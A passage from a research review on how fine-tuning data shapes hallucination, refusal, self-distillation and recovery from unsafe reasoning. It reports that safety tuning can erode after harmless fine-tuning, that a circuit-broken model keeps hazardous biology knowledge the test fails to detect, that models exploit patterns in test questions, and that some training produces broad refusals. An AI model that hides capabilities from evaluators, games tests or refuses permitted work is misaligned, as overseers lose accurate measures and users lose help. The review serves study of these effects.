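*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports Gao's account more directly. In its experiments, models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data. Developers can therefore change what a model does when it lacks knowledge, for example by using "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions in that data.

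Copying isn't the only possible explanation for Gekhman and colleagues' results, though. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the loss of known facts with newer models and tested the cause. They taught a model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Accuracy on real places fell 10.3 percentage points from its peak when the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but only 2.1 points when the names were random identifiers. With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for identifiers.

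If the model had simply learned to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. Keeping the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version reduced the loss in their main experiment from about 15 points to 2.

This is strong evidence about why models forget, but it doesn't refute Gao's argument, which concerns facts the model never knew. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the model already knew, where a habit of answering confidently does little harm.

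### Removing claims the model can't recall

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended answers, including answers about subjects the model might know little about. They split each fine-tuning answer into claims and asked the original model, Qwen3-4B, five questions about each claim, with two attempts per question. They counted a claim as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two.

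They then trained three versions on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but varied the share of known claims in the answers. The table shows the results when they asked each version for biographies of 500 people. The last column leaves out refusals.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
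| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three versions trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose answers stuck to known claims refused often. Gao's argument predicts this, because a model trained on confident answers to questions it can't answer learns to answer such questions too. The answers also contained fewer claims on average when fewer of the claims were known, so the comparison isn't perfect.

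The version trained only on known claims was more accurate partly because it declined to write about obscure people, and it gave far fewer correct facts in total. Becker and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used questions about invented concepts to compare their full method with ordinary fine-tuning. With the full method, the model declined 66.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 43.9%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%.

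Later stages of training can also make a model more cautious. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3, another language model. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of the claims in the rest were correct. After preference training and reinforcement learning, it refused to write 229, and 51.8% of the claims in the rest were correct. This fits Gao's expectation about reinforcement learning, although most of the new refusals had already appeared after preference training, before reinforcement learning began.

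*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that ordinary training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none, so learning from writers who know more than the model can't be the only reason it makes false statements.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

Some recent training methods create the same difference in knowledge on purpose. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model, the student, attempts a problem, while a second copy, the teacher, also receives the solution. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions at each step without seeing the solution.

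*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that this teaches the student to be as certain as the teacher without the teacher's evidence. But *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) predicts that the student can become less certain, because it learns the average of what the teacher would predict with different hidden information. The papers analyse different measures of the mismatch between student and teacher, which may explain why they disagree. A student that learns the average can still mislead its users because each sampled answer may be confident, as the bakery example shows.

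Experiments suggest that the difference in information matters. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a 1.7-billion-parameter student that continued from a failed attempt reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 77% for the teacher. The teacher's rate was 32% when it was given an unrelated solution. *DAPD* (2026) gave the student and teacher copies equivalent information, which reduced the unjustified confidence and preserved performance.

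According to a review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), giving the teacher extra information reduced the performance of models trained for long reasoning by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models trained mainly to follow instructions.

### Learning to return from a bad start

Fine-tuning examples usually show a good answer from the first word to the last, so, like Pomerleau's driving data, they omit recoveries from mistakes. Research by Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Maini and colleagues, suggests that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that gets past those tokens and starts to go wrong may have no training in how to stop.

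*Self-ReSET* (2026) describes this problem in models that reason at length before answering. Safety training that includes only harmless reasoning generalises poorly, because the models sometimes produce unsafe reasoning that the examples never covered. Researchers have therefore trained models on examples that start with bad reasoning, point out the problem and end with a good answer. *Self-ReSET* describes these methods as effective and reports clear gains from newer ones that use reinforcement learning to reward recovery from unsafe reasoning.

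The refusals that Maini and colleagues added to their pretraining data are a related example, but the bad start in those dialogues comes from the user, so they don't teach the model to correct its own mistakes.

Prepared examples of recovery can have the same weakness as other expert data, because bad beginnings written by someone else may differ from those the model produces. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning can reduce this mismatch by training the model on its own attempts. *Self-ReSET* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to which unsafe states a model should train on.

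Results from mathematical reasoning suggest why the choice of starting point matters. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten points and let the model continue 16 times from each. In the examples shown, the model often recovered from early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at later ones and stayed low. If unsafe reasoning behaves the same way, examples that start very late may be too hard to learn from, while very early ones may contain little to correct. Results from mathematics alone cannot establish the best starting point for safety training.

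### Testing situations the examples avoided

A model can seem reliable on ordinary inputs because its training covered them well. Maini and colleagues' standard and safety-pretrained models seemed about equally safe after safety tuning. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on harmless mathematics problems, the success rate of harmful requests nearly quadrupled for the standard model and rose only slightly for the safety-pretrained one. Similarly, chess models that seemed reliable from familiar openings made far more errors from unfamiliar ones.

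Two models can also get the same low score for different reasons. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking and filtering both produced low scores on hazardous biology. When they trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the circuit-broken model's scores soon recovered, while the filtered model's didn't change. The circuit-broken model had kept the knowledge, but the original test didn't detect it.

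Tests can also overstate what a model knows. On the original biology test, always choosing the longest of four answers gave a score of 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect the documents helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

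Success at a task is a poor guide to what a model believes. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) asked a language model what it believed about hidden parts of a game before it acted. When the model captured a piece with high stated confidence, its belief was correct in only 1 of 62 cases. A model with this fault can still win. The study doesn't examine training data, but it shows why a test should score beliefs separately from results.

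Evidence from language models directly shows that fine-tuning on unfamiliar claims can increase false statements, and that apparently safe conduct can break down after a small amount of unrelated training. The pretraining experiments used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, so the best amount of filtering may differ for those systems. The claim that a language model represents a situation poorly because its fine-tuning examples avoided it is only an inference from taxi and board-game models. Pretraining may already have taught the model a great deal about that situation.

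Developers can test this by putting the model in situations that their examples leave out. A filter's record of removed documents shows which subjects to check, and the model's own failed attempts provide realistic mistakes to start from. A tester can ask the model to describe what has gone wrong and, separately, let it continue. If it describes the problem correctly but carries on regardless, it needs practice at recovering. If it can't describe the problem, it may need examples of the situation itself.
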